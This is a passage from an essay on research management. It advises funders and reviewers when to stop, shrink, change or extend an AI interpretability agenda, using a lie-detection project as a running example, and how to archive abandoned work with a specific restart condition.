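*Stopping* is easier to justify when the team has already decided how many methods it will try. In the lie-detection example, the chance that the agenda's claim is true was 37% after two methods failed and 23% after three. A funder who would continue only above 25% should stop after the third. Writing "three unrelated methods" into the criterion also prevents arguments about which failures count and when the counting began, which could arise over ARC's red flag.

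*Shrinking* an agenda makes sense when progress depends on something that isn't available yet, such as a model needed for the decisive test. One person can keep the tools working while the others do something else. Google DeepMind made roughly this choice with sparse autoencoders. But a team can also shrink an agenda to avoid admitting that it has failed. A reviewer can check by asking what the remaining person is waiting for. If there is no answer, the agenda has already stopped, and that person should be free to leave it.

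*Changing the method* is the most tempting option, because no one has to lose a job or give up a belief. Before approving the change, the reviewer should ask what result the team predicts from the new method. For the lie detector, the team might predict that if the old method failed because it mixed up lying with fiction, the new one will halve the false alarms on novels. The reviewer would then know what to look for, and the team could test the prediction in a week. A plan to use a larger network isn't enough, because it doesn't include a prediction.

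*Extending once* is reasonable if a computing cluster was down for six weeks of a six-month project. It is much less reasonable if the team used all its time and came close, since people tend to see a narrow miss as nearly a success. The extension should last about as long as the delay, keep the original threshold, and end in one of the other three decisions.

### Leaving an agenda so that someone can restart it

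Abandoned ideas sometimes become workable later. Interpretability researchers largely gave up on reading neurons directly when the neurons looked too tangled, and some are now returning to them with better tools. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He estimates about 90% for a modern model, but the two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so comparing them doesn't show why they differ.

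An archive of the tools and a model from 2023 would let researchers test whether the methods or the networks were responsible for a missed milestone. They could apply the old tools to a new model and the new tools to the old model, then have the same judges score both sets of results. If the new tools worked nearly as well on the old model as on the new one, the field had been blaming the networks for a problem with its methods. If they worked badly on the old model, the networks had changed.

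A team that stops should keep its code, data and trained models in a form that someone outside the team can run, along with the test it failed. It should also write a few pages on what it tried and which explanation each failure ruled out. Accounts of failed attempts are particularly useful because nobody else will publish them, and the next team would otherwise repeat the same attempts. If some of the work is too sensitive to publish, a trusted outside organisation could hold it.

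The team also needs a restart condition as specific as the kill criterion. Google DeepMind's conditions for returning to sparse autoencoders included no measure, which leaves the decision to whoever is enthusiastic at the time. For the lie detector, the condition could be "Rerun the June test on each new frontier model, and reopen the project if the method leads the probe by five points on two models in a row." Requiring two models makes it less likely that a single lucky result restarts the project.

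Someone has to be responsible for running that test and have time set aside for it, perhaps two days a year. That person should also have a date for deleting the reminder. After five years without a promising result, the models and baselines will probably have changed so much that anyone who wants to retry the idea should propose it as a new project.
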